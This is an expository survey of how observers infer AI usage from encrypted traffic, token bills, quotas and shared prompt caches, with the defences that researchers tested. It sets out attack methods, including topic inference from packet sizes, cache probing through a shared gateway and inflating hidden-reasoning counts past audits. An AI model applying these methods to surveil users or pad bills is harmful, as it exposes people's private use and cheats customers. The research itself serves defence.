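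Organizations that run their own servers have to separate their users themselves. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-46570*, a vulnerability record for vLLM, confirms that matching blocks cause measurable timing differences. It rates the severity as low, partly because the attack is complex.

OpenAI now keeps cached text longer than it did in 2024, when it typically cleared entries after five to ten minutes without use. On GPT-5.6 and later models, the minimum is 30 minutes, and developers can pay for 12 hours. OpenAI guarantees the discount for cached text during that time, but not a faster response. A colleague who wants to know whether somebody has used a document may therefore learn more from the price charged than from the response time.

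## What a network observer learns from traffic to AI services, 2024 to 2026

An internet provider, employer or Wi-Fi operator can simply record the traffic that crosses its network, unlike an attacker who has to test a shared cache.

AI services normally encrypt this traffic with TLS, the standard protection for websites. TLS hides prompts and replies, but the observer can still see which service a device contacts and when, as well as the number, size, direction and spacing of the packets (the small units in which networks carry data). The device often reveals the service's name when it looks up the address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, and usually sends the name again, unencrypted, when it opens the connection. Some networks use these names to block AI services. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) tested more than 850,000 DNS servers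 with lookups for AI sites and found that China was a leading censor.

Hiding the server name helps only partly. For *From Prompts to Packets* (2025), Montieri, Nascita and Pescapè recorded 60 hours of traffic from the ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini phone apps and trained a program to classify it. Removing the server name lowered the program's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by up to 20 percentage points, but the rest of the traffic was still informative. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the destination from a Wi-Fi operator, but not from the VPN's own operator.

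### What contact times and counts show

The simplest inference is that somebody has adopted a service. Plume, which sells home Wi-Fi software to internet providers, reports in *The Next Netflix Moment* that about 22% of the homes it serves had regular AI app traffic in April 2026, up from 19% a year earlier. It also cites a survey in which 58% of US internet households reported using generative AI. The figures differ partly because a home network carries only some of a household's AI use, so the absence of AI traffic is weak evidence that nobody there uses AI.

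Hu, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Network Traffic as a Scalable Ethnographic Lens*, tested how much an observer can learn about when people use AI services. Students in a graduate engineering course agreed to send their traffic through a research VPN for three weeks. The researchers recorded server names, times and data volumes from 203 devices, but no content. AI traffic peaked between 3 and 4 p.m., stayed high from 6 to 9 p.m. and was lowest in the early morning. The researchers could also see these patterns on a single device.

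The record also showed a surge in the last week of the semester, when average daily AI use rose from roughly one hour to more than seven, although few students reported any change in their habits. The increase is credible because the number of active devices rose too, but seven hours is probably too high. The researchers had counted visits to google.com as use of Gemini, because Google's search results include AI summaries. Without Google, 14 of the 15 devices they listed in detail had less than a day of AI use in the entire study. Like the analysts who counted German messages in 1918, the researchers needed a baseline to notice the surge. They also needed the exam calendar to explain it.

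An internet provider could probably also tell when a company starts using a particular AI service and guess the company's office hours, though these studies didn't test either inference. Office hours will be harder to infer as companies use more AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, because agents also contact AI services when nobody is at work.

An observer might also try to estimate the number of prompts from the amount of data. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) gives an average of 7,593 bytes for a prompt and its reply, so 7.6 million bytes would suggest about a thousand prompts. But in Montieri and colleagues' recordings, ten hours of text chat produced 1,573 megabytes on ChatGPT and 55 on Copilot, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more unless the observer has measured the same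 app.

All of this is monitoring, since it reveals nothing about the prompts. An observer can learn more if the contact records also cover other websites. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025) studied browsing data from more than 200,000 US households in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*. From the other sites people visited during ChatGPT sessions, they inferred that households tended to use ChatGPT for things like education and job searches rather than leisure. An internet provider can see many of the same site names. Using them to guess a prompt's purpose is indirect inspection, even though the observer has used only names and times.

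### Recognizing a topic from encrypted replies

Packet sizes and spacing allow more direct inferences about the text. Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. TLS adds a roughly constant amount to each message, so a nine-letter token produces a message five bytes longer than a four-letter one. In 2024, Roy Weiss and two colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

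In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried instead to recognize a single topic, the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about it, then sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces to make every request different, so that cached results wouldn't distort the timing. For each model, they trained classifiers on 80 versions of the question and tested them on the other 20.

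Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic. Recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. McDonald and Bar Or summarized both with the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 50%, because nearly half of the requests were about money laundering. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models.

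The table gives the best AUPRC for each type of data on six models. The last column is the projected precision if the classifier catches 20% of conversations about money laundering and there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on that topic.

| Model | Timing only | Size only | Both | Precision at 10,000 to 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 64.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
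| DeepSeek R1 | 65.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 100% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 76.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.0% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 67.7% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 0.1% |

The first three models sent about one token per message, and message size alone was enough to recognize the topic. Timing alone did better than guessing, but combining it with size did not improve on size alone. Claude 3 Haiku sent about six tokens per message and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 18, which hides the lengths of individual tokens. For these two models, timing was at least as informative as size, and for Claude, using both was clearly better than using either alone.

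The last column matters most for surveillance, because few conversations are about any one topic. For 17 models, including the first three in the table, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall. If 100 out of about a million conversations were about money laundering, the observer would find 20 of them with no false alarms.

However, the experiment had too few unrelated questions to support such a precise claim. For several models, the projected precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, a drop that a single false alarm among about 2,300 test questions would produce. A test this small can't distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one in 10,000. If the true rate were one in 10,000, five out of six flagged conversations would be innocent. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that these figures are extrapolations and recommend interpreting them conservatively.

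The observer also has to choose the topic in advance and collect examples of how the same model answers questions about it. All 100 versions of the question asked much the same thing, so the replies were probably similar too. Recognizing every conversation about a topic such as political dissent would be harder. But the classifiers improved with more training data, and an observer who sees many of one person's conversations could combine the evidence.

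### Padding, batching and extra packets

Providers can disguise packet sizes with padding, which adds a random amount of meaningless text to each message. They can also use batching, which sends several tokens together. Packet injection disguises both size and timing by adding fake messages at random intervals.

McDonald and Bar Or measured all three defenses on GPT-4o mini, where they worked relatively poorly. Padding reduced the AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%, batching five tokens at a time reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and injection reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Batching was much more effective on most of the other models they tried. Injection doesn't slow replies, but it typically doubles or triples the traffic.

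An attack with an AUPRC of 93% may still not be much use for finding rare conversations. In the main experiment, Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% without padding, but its projected precision at 20% recall was only 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or believe that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, though better methods could bring it back.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defenses in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some others declined or never replied. All the results in the table predate these defenses.

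*SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the 2024 token-length attack as ineffective now that several providers use padding and batching. It also notes that the *NetEcho* attack (2025) can still reconstruct text in fields with a structured vocabulary, such as medicine and law. Recovering text is the most revealing form of indirect inspection, but the attacker still needs to know what such conversations usually contain.

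### Which agent somebody uses, and what it suggests about them

Agents produce more varied traffic than plain chatbots because they search the web, run code and create images. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 popular GPTs, versions of ChatGPT customized for particular tasks. All 50 share the address chatgpt.com, so the server name doesn't reveal which one a person is using.

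The researchers' attack, AgentPrint, divides a conversation's traffic record into 1,800 equal time slices and counts the packets and bytes going each way in each one. An image request, for example, produces some text, a pause and then a large transfer. A neural network trained on 7,311 recordings identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.87 when users chose only among the 50 known agents and the observer saw all their traffic, including visits to linked sites. The score was 0.81 when the observer saw only the traffic with ChatGPT and users could also choose unfamiliar agents.

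In Intel's scheme, identifying the agent still counts as monitoring, because it shows which asset somebody used. But an observer can also learn a lot about people from the specialized agents they use. For example, someone who regularly consults a diagnostic agent may be a doctor or a patient.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer users' occupations from the agents they used most. They compared each agent's abilities with a US government database of work activities and ranked 12 occupational groups by how well each matched. This is a form of frequency analysis that uses job descriptions as auxiliary knowledge. For 3,306 simulated users in jobs well suited to AI, the correct group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time.

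For 49 real people, the figure was 69.1%, but this result is weaker than it looks. The researchers surveyed these people about which agents they would probably use at work instead of recording their traffic, then added random errors to imitate mistakes in identifying the agents. The sample also included 13 managers, 12 technologists and 8 clerks or service workers, so always guessing those three groups would have been right for 67% of the participants. The first guess is better evidence because it was right 46% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing "manager".

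### How well the attacks worked in 2026

In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues compared several of these inferences under the same conditions in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts, 100 times each, to each of ten open models and recorded the encrypted traffic. They also recorded traffic from teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as coding and contract analysis.

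In the detailed analysis, the classifier identified the model 95.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy was 30.2% with total volume and direction alone, 66.5% with timing, and 94.2% with the pattern of bursts, meaning runs of packets in one direction. Part of this signal may come from the server software. The size of the smallest burst in a reply was nearly constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten models, which could reflect a fixed record that the server adds to the stream. If so, a provider might be able to remove that part of the signal easily.

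Inferring the type of prompt was harder. With six categories, such as summarizing and mathematics, accuracy was 67.4% from replies alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Identifying the model tells the observer which asset somebody used, while identifying the type of prompt is indirect inspection of the prompt. For teams of agents, the classifier identified the task about 85% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives higher figures for all three tests: 97.7%, 76.7% and 90.7%.)

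The researchers then changed the conditions to see what would weaken the attacks.

| Change | What the observer infers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Extra wording around each prompt | Model | 93.2% | 69.5% |
| Different randomness setting (0.3) | Model | 93.2% | 75.0% |
| 20 possible models instead of 5 | Model | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| One agent visible instead of up to four, agents communicate directly | Task | 84.3% | 66.5% |
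| One agent visible instead of up to four, central planner | Task | 85.9% | 78.0% |
| Team organized differently from the training examples | Task | 83.0% | 52.0% |

The attacks still worked well with more candidates, but less well when the traffic no longer resembled the training examples. A classifier trained on one way of using a model may not work on another.

These conditions also favor the observer. The models were small and ran on the researchers' own server, the observer knew where each interaction began and ended, and every correct answer was on the list of candidates. Pouryousef and colleagues discuss padding, batching and dummy packets as defenses but didn't test them, so their accuracy figures may not apply to commercial services that already disguise their traffic.

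## Bills, token counts and quotas as usage signals, 2025 to 2026

The provider charges by the token, so it counts tokens exactly and returns the counts with each response, whereas a network observer has to estimate them from packets. Anyone who can see these counts, or a bill computed from them, can learn something about how the customer uses AI and sometimes about how other customers do.

### From token counts to a price

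In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reproduce the usage fields for one math problem they sent to OpenAI's o4-mini. The prompt had 130 tokens, none from the cache. The response had 2,950 tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning, which the model writes while working out an answer and the provider doesn't show. The customer saw the other 326 tokens but paid for all 2,950.

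The price of a call follows from these fields. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, use this formula to check bills:

cost = (input − cached) × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price.

The input count includes cached tokens, so the formula subtracts them before applying the full input price. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (Cochran, 2026) gives prices for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 of $5 per million uncached input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

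Suppose a customer sends a prompt of 4,096 tokens at these prices, and ignore the output and any charge for writing to the cache. If nothing is cached, the prompt costs about 2.05 cents. If 3,891 tokens come from the cache, it costs about 0.30 cents. The charge alone therefore reveals a cache hit, even if the provider removes the cached-token field. The customer can also work out how many tokens matched:

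cached = (input × input price − cost) / (input price − cached price).

Even when a charge is rounded to the nearest hundredth of a cent, a customer can work out the number of cached tokens to within about 11. The customer knows the length of the reply and can subtract its price first. Charges for writing to the cache make a cache hit even easier to recognize. At Anthropic's price of $6.25 per million tokens written, the uncached prompt would cost 2.56 cents. Cochran found that the state of the cache could change the cost of identical work by a factor of about 12.5.

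### Why a monthly total reveals much less

A monthly total is the sum of many such charges. At the same prices, $100 could pay for 20 million uncached input tokens, 200 million cached input tokens, 4 million output tokens, or any of about 40 trillion mixtures of the three. Even if every call used the 4,096-token prompt above and produced no output, $100 would cover about 4,900 calls without caching or 33,700 with it.

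An observer who knows the workload can learn much more from a bill. Suppose the former contractor from the first example loses access to the lender's log but still receives its invoices. If she knows that each loan application costs 3 cents to process and that nothing else uses the account, she can work out from a $36 bill that there were 1,200 applications that month, or 40 a night. If the lender starts using the same account for a chatbot, her estimate will be too high, and she won't be able to tell why from the total.

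Many bills also itemize charges. In *Batch API charged $212 for gpt-5.4-pro with zero completed results* (2026), an OpenAI customer quotes a cost export that lists the service, the model, $26.41 for input and $185.99 for output. Dividing a charge by the public price per token gives a token count. For example, a charge of $112.437 at $30 per million output tokens means about 3,747,900 tokens, with a rounding error of less than 20. But a bill can mislead an observer about what a company is doing. This customer reported being charged for batches that delivered no results.

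### Cached-token counts on a shared gateway

After Gu and colleagues' audit of 17 providers, most providers kept each organization's prompt cache separate. That doesn't help customers whose requests all reach the provider under one organization's name. This can happen at a gateway, a service that gives customers access to many providers' models through one account. OpenRouter, a popular gateway, normally forwards requests using its own credentials, so the provider sees one very large customer.

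In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether this arrangement let OpenRouter's customers detect one another's prompts. The tests ran from November 12 to December 8, 2025, on one model each from Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI. Requests went directly to the provider, through OpenRouter with its shared credentials, or through OpenRouter with customers' own keys. Fahey tried each route with one account and with two, for six configurations per provider.

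Fahey took 250 pairs of measurements for each configuration. The first measurement in each pair used a new prompt of 4,096 random letters, which could not match anything in the cache. For the second, a simulated victim sent another random prompt, and then the attacker sent one with the same first 3,891 tokens but a different ending.

Fahey compared the response times using Gu and colleagues' statistical test and their strict threshold of 10<sup>−8</sup>. He also checked the cached-token field and counted a hit when the cached tokens covered more than 90% of the shared opening. The table shows the results with two accounts.

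| Provider | Direct | Shared credentials: best advantage from timing | Shared credentials: cached-token field | Customers' own keys |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | 0.17 | Hit in every response that reported a count | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | 0.36 | Not reported | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | 0.07 | Hit in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

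The timing advantages follow from the published *p*-values, and only the one for Fireworks passed the threshold. Groq's 0.17 was barely higher than the 0.15 in the direct test, where the two accounts didn't share a cache. Timing at Groq was so erratic that, in the direct test with one account, responses to cached prompts took longer on average than responses to new ones. But whenever a response included a count in the cached-token field, it showed that Groq had reused text from the other account.

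A count like this also produces almost no false alarms, since two random prompts would never share thousands of letters by chance. An attacker checking a long list of rarely used documents could therefore trust nearly every hit, unlike with the timing measurements in Song and colleagues' document test.

OpenAI's 4.8% amounts to 12 hits in 250 attempts. Fahey's rule for a positive result required hits in more than half of the attempts, but even a few matches between random prompts show that the separation was incomplete. The rate may be low because the attacker's request seldom reaches the cache server that holds the victim's text. A miss at OpenAI is therefore very weak evidence that nobody used a text.

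When customers supplied their own keys, accounts no longer shared a cache at any of the three providers, though caching within each account continued. Since the requests still went through OpenRouter, the shared credentials seem to have been the cause.

Fahey's tests were easier than a real attack would be. He sent requests only half a second apart and set both accounts to use the same provider. A real attacker would have to guess which provider the victim used and check before the cache entry expired. Fahey also tested only one model per provider and used random letters instead of realistic prompts. He warned that attackers might be able to reconstruct other customers' prompts, but he didn't try it.

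Fahey first contacted OpenRouter on November 14, 2025, and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after he gave its team access.

### What hidden-reasoning counts reveal

For many reasoning models, hidden tokens make up most of the bill. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured about 25 hidden tokens for every visible one on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 39 on o1 and 46 on o3-mini. They list several reasons providers hide the reasoning, including that competitors could use it to copy the model.

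The count of hidden reasoning tokens shows whether a model used hidden reasoning on a request, and roughly how much. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) used the count this way when it gave language models a graduate economics exam. Under a plain call, several models that the author had marked as capable of reasoning returned no hidden tokens, while a few others returned many thousands. The author also kept the count as a measure of effort. An observer with counts for individual requests could similarly guess which of a company's questions were hard.

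An adversary can learn much less from the count about what those questions were. Sun and colleagues trained simple neural networks to predict the count, and the predictions came within 25% of the true value for only 20% to 29% of problems, depending on the subject. Wang and colleagues did better with PALACE, a language model trained to predict the count from the prompt and the answer. In one test, 64% of its predictions were within 33% of the true value. If the count is this hard to predict from a prompt and its answer, it can't reveal much about the prompt. Neither group tried to infer a prompt from the count.

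The total number of output tokens can reveal more if the observer knows the task. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) inferred which language a victim was translating into from the number of output tokens and the size of the text in bytes. The ratio between the two depends on the language, because a model splits some languages into many more tokens than others. They first translated 1,000 sentences into each language, then compared the results with up to 50 of the victim's translations. Average precision was 77% to 83% on three translation models with 10 to 13 possible languages.

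They also found that models asked to classify a text and explain their decision often write longer explanations for some answers than for others. When the prompt included examples that exaggerated this difference, GPT-4o's answer could be inferred from the number of tokens 87% of the time. Even a bill that shows only totals can reveal how many answers were of each kind. Suppose the lender's model writes about 60 tokens when it approves an application and 180 when it rejects one. An observer who knows these averages and sees that 40 calls produced 3,600 tokens can work out that about ten were rejections, without seeing the text of any application.

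Leaving out the reasoning token field doesn't necessarily hide the count. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a developer shows a Gemini response with 15 prompt tokens, 18 visible output tokens and a total of 175. The remaining 142 tokens are presumably hidden reasoning. In *o3-mini not returning reasoning tokens*, tomdicarlo (2026) describes a similar case at Microsoft, where the reasoning field always showed zero but the output token count still rose with the reasoning setting.

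### What colleagues can see

People who share an account can often see one another's use in a dashboard. In *Understanding GPT-5 mini pricing confusion (total output tokens missing bug)*, an OpenAI customer describes a dashboard that showed a "total" of 2,408,624 tokens for 451 requests. The customer concluded that this total included only input, and that adding output would bring it to about 6.9 million. If so, a colleague who took the label literally would have underestimated the account's token use by about two thirds. The average input of 5,341 tokens per request would suggest that people were sending documents or long instructions, not one-line questions.

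Some companies rank their employees by token use. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) links these internal leaderboards to a culture of "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. A leaderboard shows who uses the most tokens, but it is a worse guide to who relies on AI for their work when people use extra tokens to climb the ranking.

Shared quotas can also reveal colleagues' use. Some APIs limit how many tokens an organization can use per minute and return the remaining allowance in a header with each response. Suppose an employee sees 90,000 tokens remaining, sends a request that uses 1,000, and then sees 60,000. Colleagues must have used at least 29,000 in the meantime, and more if part of the allowance was restored. By checking regularly, the employee could see when other teams were busy without access to the dashboard.

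A daily quota gives a coarser signal. In *Complimentary Tokens Being Charged (Again)* (2026), a customer describes OpenAI's free daily pools of one million and ten million tokens, which reset at midnight UTC. A response field shows who is paying. If several people share the larger pool and one of them finds it empty after using a million tokens, the others have used nine million. However, the customer was writing because OpenAI had charged for tokens that should have been free, so an unexpected charge doesn't prove that a pool is empty.

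### Companies known by their token totals

In October 2025, OpenAI gave awards to customers that had processed 10 billion, 100 billion or one trillion tokens through its API. Each award carried the customer's name, according to *Tokens of Appreciation* (edwinarbus, 2025), a post on OpenAI's forum. Some companies then published their own totals. Shopify's chief technology officer, for example, shared a photo of the company's trillion-token plaque, according to *OpenAI Token Award Plaque* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025).

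A trillion tokens spread over a year would be about 1.9 million tokens a minute. The number doesn't show what the company used them for, or even roughly what it paid. At the Claude prices above, a trillion tokens could cost anything from $500,000, if they were all cached input, to $25 million, if they were all output.

The market research company Discuss (2025) announced that it had passed 10 billion tokens and was the only company in its field among the 141 on OpenAI's list. This doesn't show that Discuss leads its market, although its press release presented it as a sign of that. A competitor could be a heavy user of another provider's models, or could have split its use between several OpenAI organizations, which OpenAI said it had no good way of combining. Some customers replied to the forum post that they had reached 10 billion in August, after the July 23 cut-off. Others said they had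 qualified in time but hadn't heard from OpenAI.

A list of 30 supposed trillion-token customers also circulated online. Wccftech's *Duolingo Allegedly Tops A List Of OpenAI's Top 30 Customers* reported that the head of a security company had shared it on X and that OpenAI had not verified it. Shopify's plaque later supported its entry on the list. Analytics India Magazine inferred from the list that the heaviest users were mostly established companies and had built AI into their operations, not just experimented with it.

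If totals this large are correct, the inference about continuous use is reasonable. But the list also included OpenRouter, whose total consists largely of requests it passes on for customers, so a large total may not reflect a company's own use.

### Why customers need detailed counts

Providers could reveal less by sending only a monthly total, but customers would then find it harder to detect overcharging. In July 2026, Ben_B, who runs chess games between language models, reported being overcharged in *Gpt-5.6* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum. Each request asked for a single move. One four-character reply was listed with 21,064 tokens of hidden reasoning, but OpenAI counted 466,818 output tokens. Ben_B calculated that OpenAI had charged about $320 for two days of use that should have cost $36.

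The detailed fields suggested a likely cause. The models divided their reasoning into segments, and the output count seemed to add the running total again after each one. With *R* reasoning tokens in *k* equal segments, the count would be about *R*(*k* + 3)/2 plus the visible tokens. Another customer's response had 3,624 reasoning tokens, seven segments and a four-character move. Counting the move as four tokens, the formula gives 18,124, the number reported.

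Ben_B also had evidence that didn't come from OpenAI. If the highest count had been real, the model would have written about 2,000 tokens a second for 226 seconds. With the reasoning count instead, the speed works out to 60 to 92 tokens a second across all the calls. OpenAI's support staff escalated the report, but the thread contains no confirmed cause or record of a refund for this problem.

Lin and colleagues used token counts to check the bills of ten commercial gateways. For GPT-4o, eight charged what their published prices and reported counts implied. The other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more. This check needs separate counts for input, cached and output tokens, because each has its own price. It can't detect a gateway that applies the right prices to false counts.

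Detailed bills threaten some kinds of privacy more than others. A customer who sees how many reasoning tokens their own request used learns nothing about anyone else. But when customers share a cache, the cached-token count also depends on what others have sent, so it can reveal something about their requests. Separate caches would prevent this while letting customers check their discounts. Colleagues or outsiders who see the bill may still learn about requests they didn't make.

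### Audits of hidden tokens

A customer can count the visible tokens but has to trust the provider's count of the hidden reasoning tokens. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting an independent auditor check that count without reading all the reasoning. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and computes an embedding for each token and each block. It then combines hashes of these embeddings into a single code and gives the code to the auditor, so the provider can't change the embeddings later without detection.

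The auditor asks for a random sample and checks that it matches the code. The auditor also uses a small neural network to test whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer, which is meant to catch providers that pad the reasoning with filler. In the best case, the method detected 94.7% of inflated counts while revealing less than 40% of the embeddings and less than 4% of the tokens. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, it detected 40.1% of inflated counts.

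Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, showed that a dishonest provider could defeat this check by submitting the same genuine reasoning several times. The repeated blocks passed because they were relevant to the answer. On average, the provider could inflate the hidden count by 1,469%, which would turn a $100 charge for reasoning into about $1,569. Rejecting exact duplicates didn't prevent this, because adding a few tokens to each copy changed its hash.

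PALACE works without access to the reasoning, but it is trained on examples that the provider supplies. Hoque and colleagues put false counts into some of those examples and linked them to the phrase "Think harder". When the provider later added the phrase to an answer, PALACE's estimate rose by an average of 247%, so a similarly inflated bill would look normal.

A provider could still overcharge customers who saw the full reasoning, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. Hoque and colleagues tested a third audit, which looks for suspicious patterns across many reports. They added 10,000 tokens to every tenth report and subtracted 41 from each of the others. This raised the total by 50.85% without triggering the audit's alarm.

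These experiments show what a dishonest provider could do, not that any provider has done it. All three audits failed because they relied on evidence that the provider controlled. Hoque and colleagues suggest counting tokens inside protected hardware that signs a receipt. The receipt would establish how many tokens a visible text contains, but a provider could still feed fake reasoning into the counter. Preventing this would require tying the receipt to the model's actual computation.

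*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposed TokenProv, a system for auditing bills across a chain of services, designed for AI agents that make many calls through a gateway. For each call, the provider records five token counts: newly processed input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and output. The gateway and the provider both sign a record when the provider accepts a call. An auditor then matches every accepted call to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. A gateway that charged twice for one call and left out another would fail this test, even if its total looked right.

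The strongest version proves that the counts match the computation, using protected hardware or a cryptographic proof. The provider can delay the proof until someone requests an audit. In a test with eight calls, delaying it cut the time the protocol added during the calls from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. A simpler version with only signed receipts added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request and kept throughput at 94% to 107% of normal. The auditor rejected all 1,600 fraud attempts in the researchers' tests.

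TokenProv uses cryptographic commitments to limit what an audit reveals, and Du and colleagues prove it keeps data confidential except for leaks they specify. But the auditor still has to match individual calls, which requires a far more detailed record than an invoice. A customer that wants to keep its AI use private has to decide who may hold that record and for how long.

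## Can use be hidden from other tenants? Defences and their limits, 2025 to 2026

A customer may need detailed token counts to check a bill, but doesn't need to know whether a stranger has recently sent the same text. The separate caches that providers adopted after Gu and colleagues' audit keep this private, but they use more computing time because the server has to process a popular text again for every customer who sends it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to share a cache without letting tenants detect one another's texts in it.

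### A separate cache for each account

A provider can separate tenants with a salt, an extra value that goes into the labels of stored text. The vLLM server cuts each prompt into blocks and labels every block with a hash of its own tokens and the previous block's label, according to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*. With a salt *s*, the first two labels are

*h*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*s*, block 1) and *h*<sub>2</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, block 2).

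A different salt changes the first label and therefore all the later ones. If two accounts with different salts send the same contract, there is no match, so neither can tell from the cache whether the other has sent it.

The best argument for salting is that nobody has to decide which texts are sensitive or which customers are suspicious. Addagada's proposed system, KVGov, computes each account's salt from a secret key, so other tenants can't guess it. In his simulation, salting cut the success rate of three known attacks from 100% to zero. He notes that both figures follow from how he built the simulation, and bases his security claim on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. Salting adds about 1.3 microseconds to the time it takes to compute a label.

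The main drawback of separate caches is lost reuse. They protect customers "without compromising performance", as vLLM's documentation puts it, only if different customers' prompts rarely begin the same way. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that separate caches delayed the first token by 2% to 9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8% to 39% on one with 70 billion. In conversations with two much larger models, the delay was 50% for Qwen3-235B and 118% for DeepSeek-R1. The loss depends on what customers send. In one collection of task prompts, the reuse rate was 63% between users and zero within a single user's prompts. In a collection of long chats, it was 9% between users and 31% within a single user's prompts.

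Addagada suggests applying the salt only from the point where a shared template ends. He estimates that customers would keep about 93% of the time saved by full sharing if 2,000 of a prompt's 2,119 tokens belong to the template, and 63% with a 1,500-token template. He extrapolated these figures from response times and didn't measure such a system. A tenant could still find out whether anybody is using the template. Addagada argues that text common to everyone can't distinguish one user from another, but a company might want to keep its use of a little-known template private.

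Developers who can't change the server can get nearly the same protection by putting a customer identifier at the very start of each prompt. Since a cache match has to begin with the first token, this prevents almost all cache reuse between customers. If customers can write the whole prompt, the identifier also has to be hard to guess. Neither method protects a semantic cache, which matches prompts by meaning, so Addagada recommends giving each customer a separate search index in that case.

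### Sharing only text that looks harmless

Chu and colleagues designed SafeKV to recover some of the lost reuse. It treats every new block as private until background checks clear it for reuse by other customers. Simple rules first detect patterns such as email addresses and bank details. A small language model then checks for less obvious private information, and if its result is uncertain, the main model checks the text again along with the recent conversation. The checks don't delay replies, so a slow check only postpones sharing.

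SafeKV reduced the 50% delay on Qwen3-235B to 12%, and the 118% delay on DeepSeek-R1 to 34%. The server also processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as with separate caches. In more than 94% of the observation periods in simulated attacks, the attacker couldn't reliably recognize a hit on sensitive text.

The small model classified about 97% of ordinary test prompts correctly, but only about half of the longer prompts in which context mattered. With a strong main model, accuracy on the longer prompts rose to more than 90%. SafeKV also monitors reuse and makes a block private again if the pattern looks like an attack. Chu and colleagues contradict themselves on what triggers this rule, describing it in one place as unusually many different users per hit and in another as unusually few. In either case, an attacker who wants to check a single known text may have the answer before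 the monitor reacts.

The use of a text can also be secret even when the text itself is harmless. In Song and colleagues' example of the investment firm, the financial statements are public and contain nothing a privacy detector should flag, so SafeKV could share them and a competitor could detect that somebody had used them.

### Blocking reuse after a second user

In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) proposed a system that tracks who reuses a text instead of what it contains. It records which user created each block. When a second user reuses some of those blocks, it flags the last one they share. After that, a user can reuse text beyond the flag only if they created the next block themselves.

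Suppose customers of a support service each send the same instructions followed by their own name. The second customer's prompt matches the first customer's up to the name, so the system flags the end of the instructions. An attacker who then tries one name after another can reuse the instructions but gets no match on another customer's name.

CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches, and its bookkeeping added only 0.007 milliseconds per request. In tests on four collections of real prompts, it protected 96.12% of those containing private information. The researchers' reimplementation of SafeKV, whose code isn't public, protected 96.95%.

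Pennas and colleagues acknowledge two gaps. The system doesn't protect private information in a prompt's first block, and it doesn't stop an attacker whose first guess is correct, because there is no flag yet. An attacker who had to guess missing words could get the first guess right for 3.24% of prompts on average. A tenant checking whether anyone has used a known text already has the whole document and doesn't need to guess, so the second gap is much more serious in that case.

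The system can also turn off its protection when hits and misses take about the same time, as they often do on a busy server. This improves performance, but it assumes that a tenant can detect a hit only by timing the response to the text being tested.

### Adding delays

Gu and colleagues suggested delaying cache hits until they look like misses. The provider could still share one cache and save computing time, but replies would be slower. Chu and colleagues cite earlier work in which caching cut the time to the first token by up to 73%, and most of that reduction would be lost.

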